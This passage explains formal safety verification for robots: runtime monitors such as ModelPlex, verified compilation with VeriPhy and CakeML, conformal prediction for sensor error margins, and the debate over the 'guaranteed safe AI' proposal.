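Students can practice choosing what a model leaves open. In a course described in *The Significance of Symbolic Logic for Scientific Education* (2024), they design a robot controller, model its surroundings and prove the controller safe. They have to decide which behavior they don't know and let the model vary there. Before the final version, they submit one they only believe is safe and get feedback on it.

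### Checking the model while the robot runs

Smith noted that action can test a model. An industrial robot that reaches for a wheel on a conveyor belt can use cameras or force sensors to check whether the wheel's position matches its model. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex applies this idea in a runtime monitor. It derives a formula from the verified model and uses it to check whether the model allows each change in the sensor readings. If a change is not allowed, the robot switches to a fallback action such as an emergency stop.

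Suppose the robot in the braking example starts to brake. After 0.1 seconds, the model predicts a speed of 0.8 meters per second, but the measured wheel speed is 0.9. The floor must be slippery, and at this rate the full stopping distance is 0.50 meters instead of 0.25. The monitor detects the problem after one step, which may be too late if the obstacle is 0.30 meters away. An emergency stop wouldn't help much either, because it depends on grip from the same floor.

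A monitor can also miss consistent errors. If the range finder always reads 5 centimeters too far, the measured distance still shrinks as the model predicts, so the monitor detects nothing wrong until the robot touches the obstacle. Detecting this error takes a second sensor or a known landmark.

Engineers can correct a model that turns out to be wrong. Ruan and colleagues run their programs on the real robot, add the discrepancies to the simulation as new physical parameters or task rules, and refine the programs again. A proof also has to be redone for the corrected model, unless its margins already cover the change.

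### From the proof to the motors

Verified compilation deals with rounding and compiler bugs. VeriPhy, which Brandon Bohrer and colleagues presented in 2018, starts from a robot model that someone has proved safe and produces machine code in several steps:

1. ModelPlex derives monitors for the controller and for the physical surroundings.
2. The monitors' formulas, which use exact real numbers, become calculations with intervals. Instead of a rounded value, the program computes a lower and an upper limit that certainly contain the exact one.
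3. The compiler CakeML, which has its own correctness proof, translates the result into machine code.

Proofs connect the steps from the model to the machine code, so a safety property of the model also holds for the code. The verified code acts as a shield for an unverified controller. Because it uses interval arithmetic, the shield can intervene unnecessarily when the exact value is close to a limit, but it won't allow an action because of a rounding error.

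VeriPhy's developers tested it on ordinary robot hardware. Its guarantee still depends on that hardware, on sensors and motors that work as described, and on surroundings that match the model. The monitor checks whether the surroundings match while the robot runs, but only as far as the sensors can measure them.

### How far off the sensors can be

Nobody can derive the margin Δ from the design of a neural network that estimates distances from camera images, so engineers estimate it from data with a statistical method called conformal prediction. For example, an engineer can compare 99 of the network's estimates with tape-measure readings, sort the errors by size, and use the 95th smallest as Δ. If the robot's next estimate comes from the same conditions as these 99, its error has at least a 95 percent chance of being no larger than Δ.

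This guarantee holds for a network of any size, but 95 percent is low for a robot. At ten estimates per second, an average of one estimate every two seconds may exceed the margin. Raising the figure to 99.99 percent takes at least 9,999 measured errors. The guarantee also lapses when conditions change, such as when a robot calibrated in daylight works at night or encounters its first glass door.

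A proof that relies on an error margin Δ gives a probabilistic guarantee. The proof can show that the robot stops in time whenever the error stays within Δ, and the data show how often the error does. Reporting the proof without that frequency makes the robot sound safer than it is.

### Proofs about AI systems in the physical world

The argument between Smith, Fetzer and their critics has resumed on a larger scale. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed "guaranteed safe AI". Their approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that certifies that an AI system meets the specification relative to the model. The model can include uncertainty, so the verifier may establish an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than prove that harm is impossible.

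Andrew Dickson objected the same year that proofs concern symbols, and that the physical systems that matter most, such as human bodies and societies, are far too complex to model and measure well enough. Smith had made much the same point about missile warnings. Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to describe everything if its assumptions are cautious enough. The obstacle-avoidance proofs support this for a narrow task, since they need only an upper limit on a pedestrian's speed and don't depend on where the person wants to go.

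That reply becomes weaker as the task gets broader. For "stop before you hit someone", the limits are a few numbers that engineers can measure. A specification for a household robot that must do no harm would have to cover hot coffee, the medicine cabinet and a child who copies the robot, and a cautious model would have to set limits on what could result from each. No published proof comes close to covering all of this.
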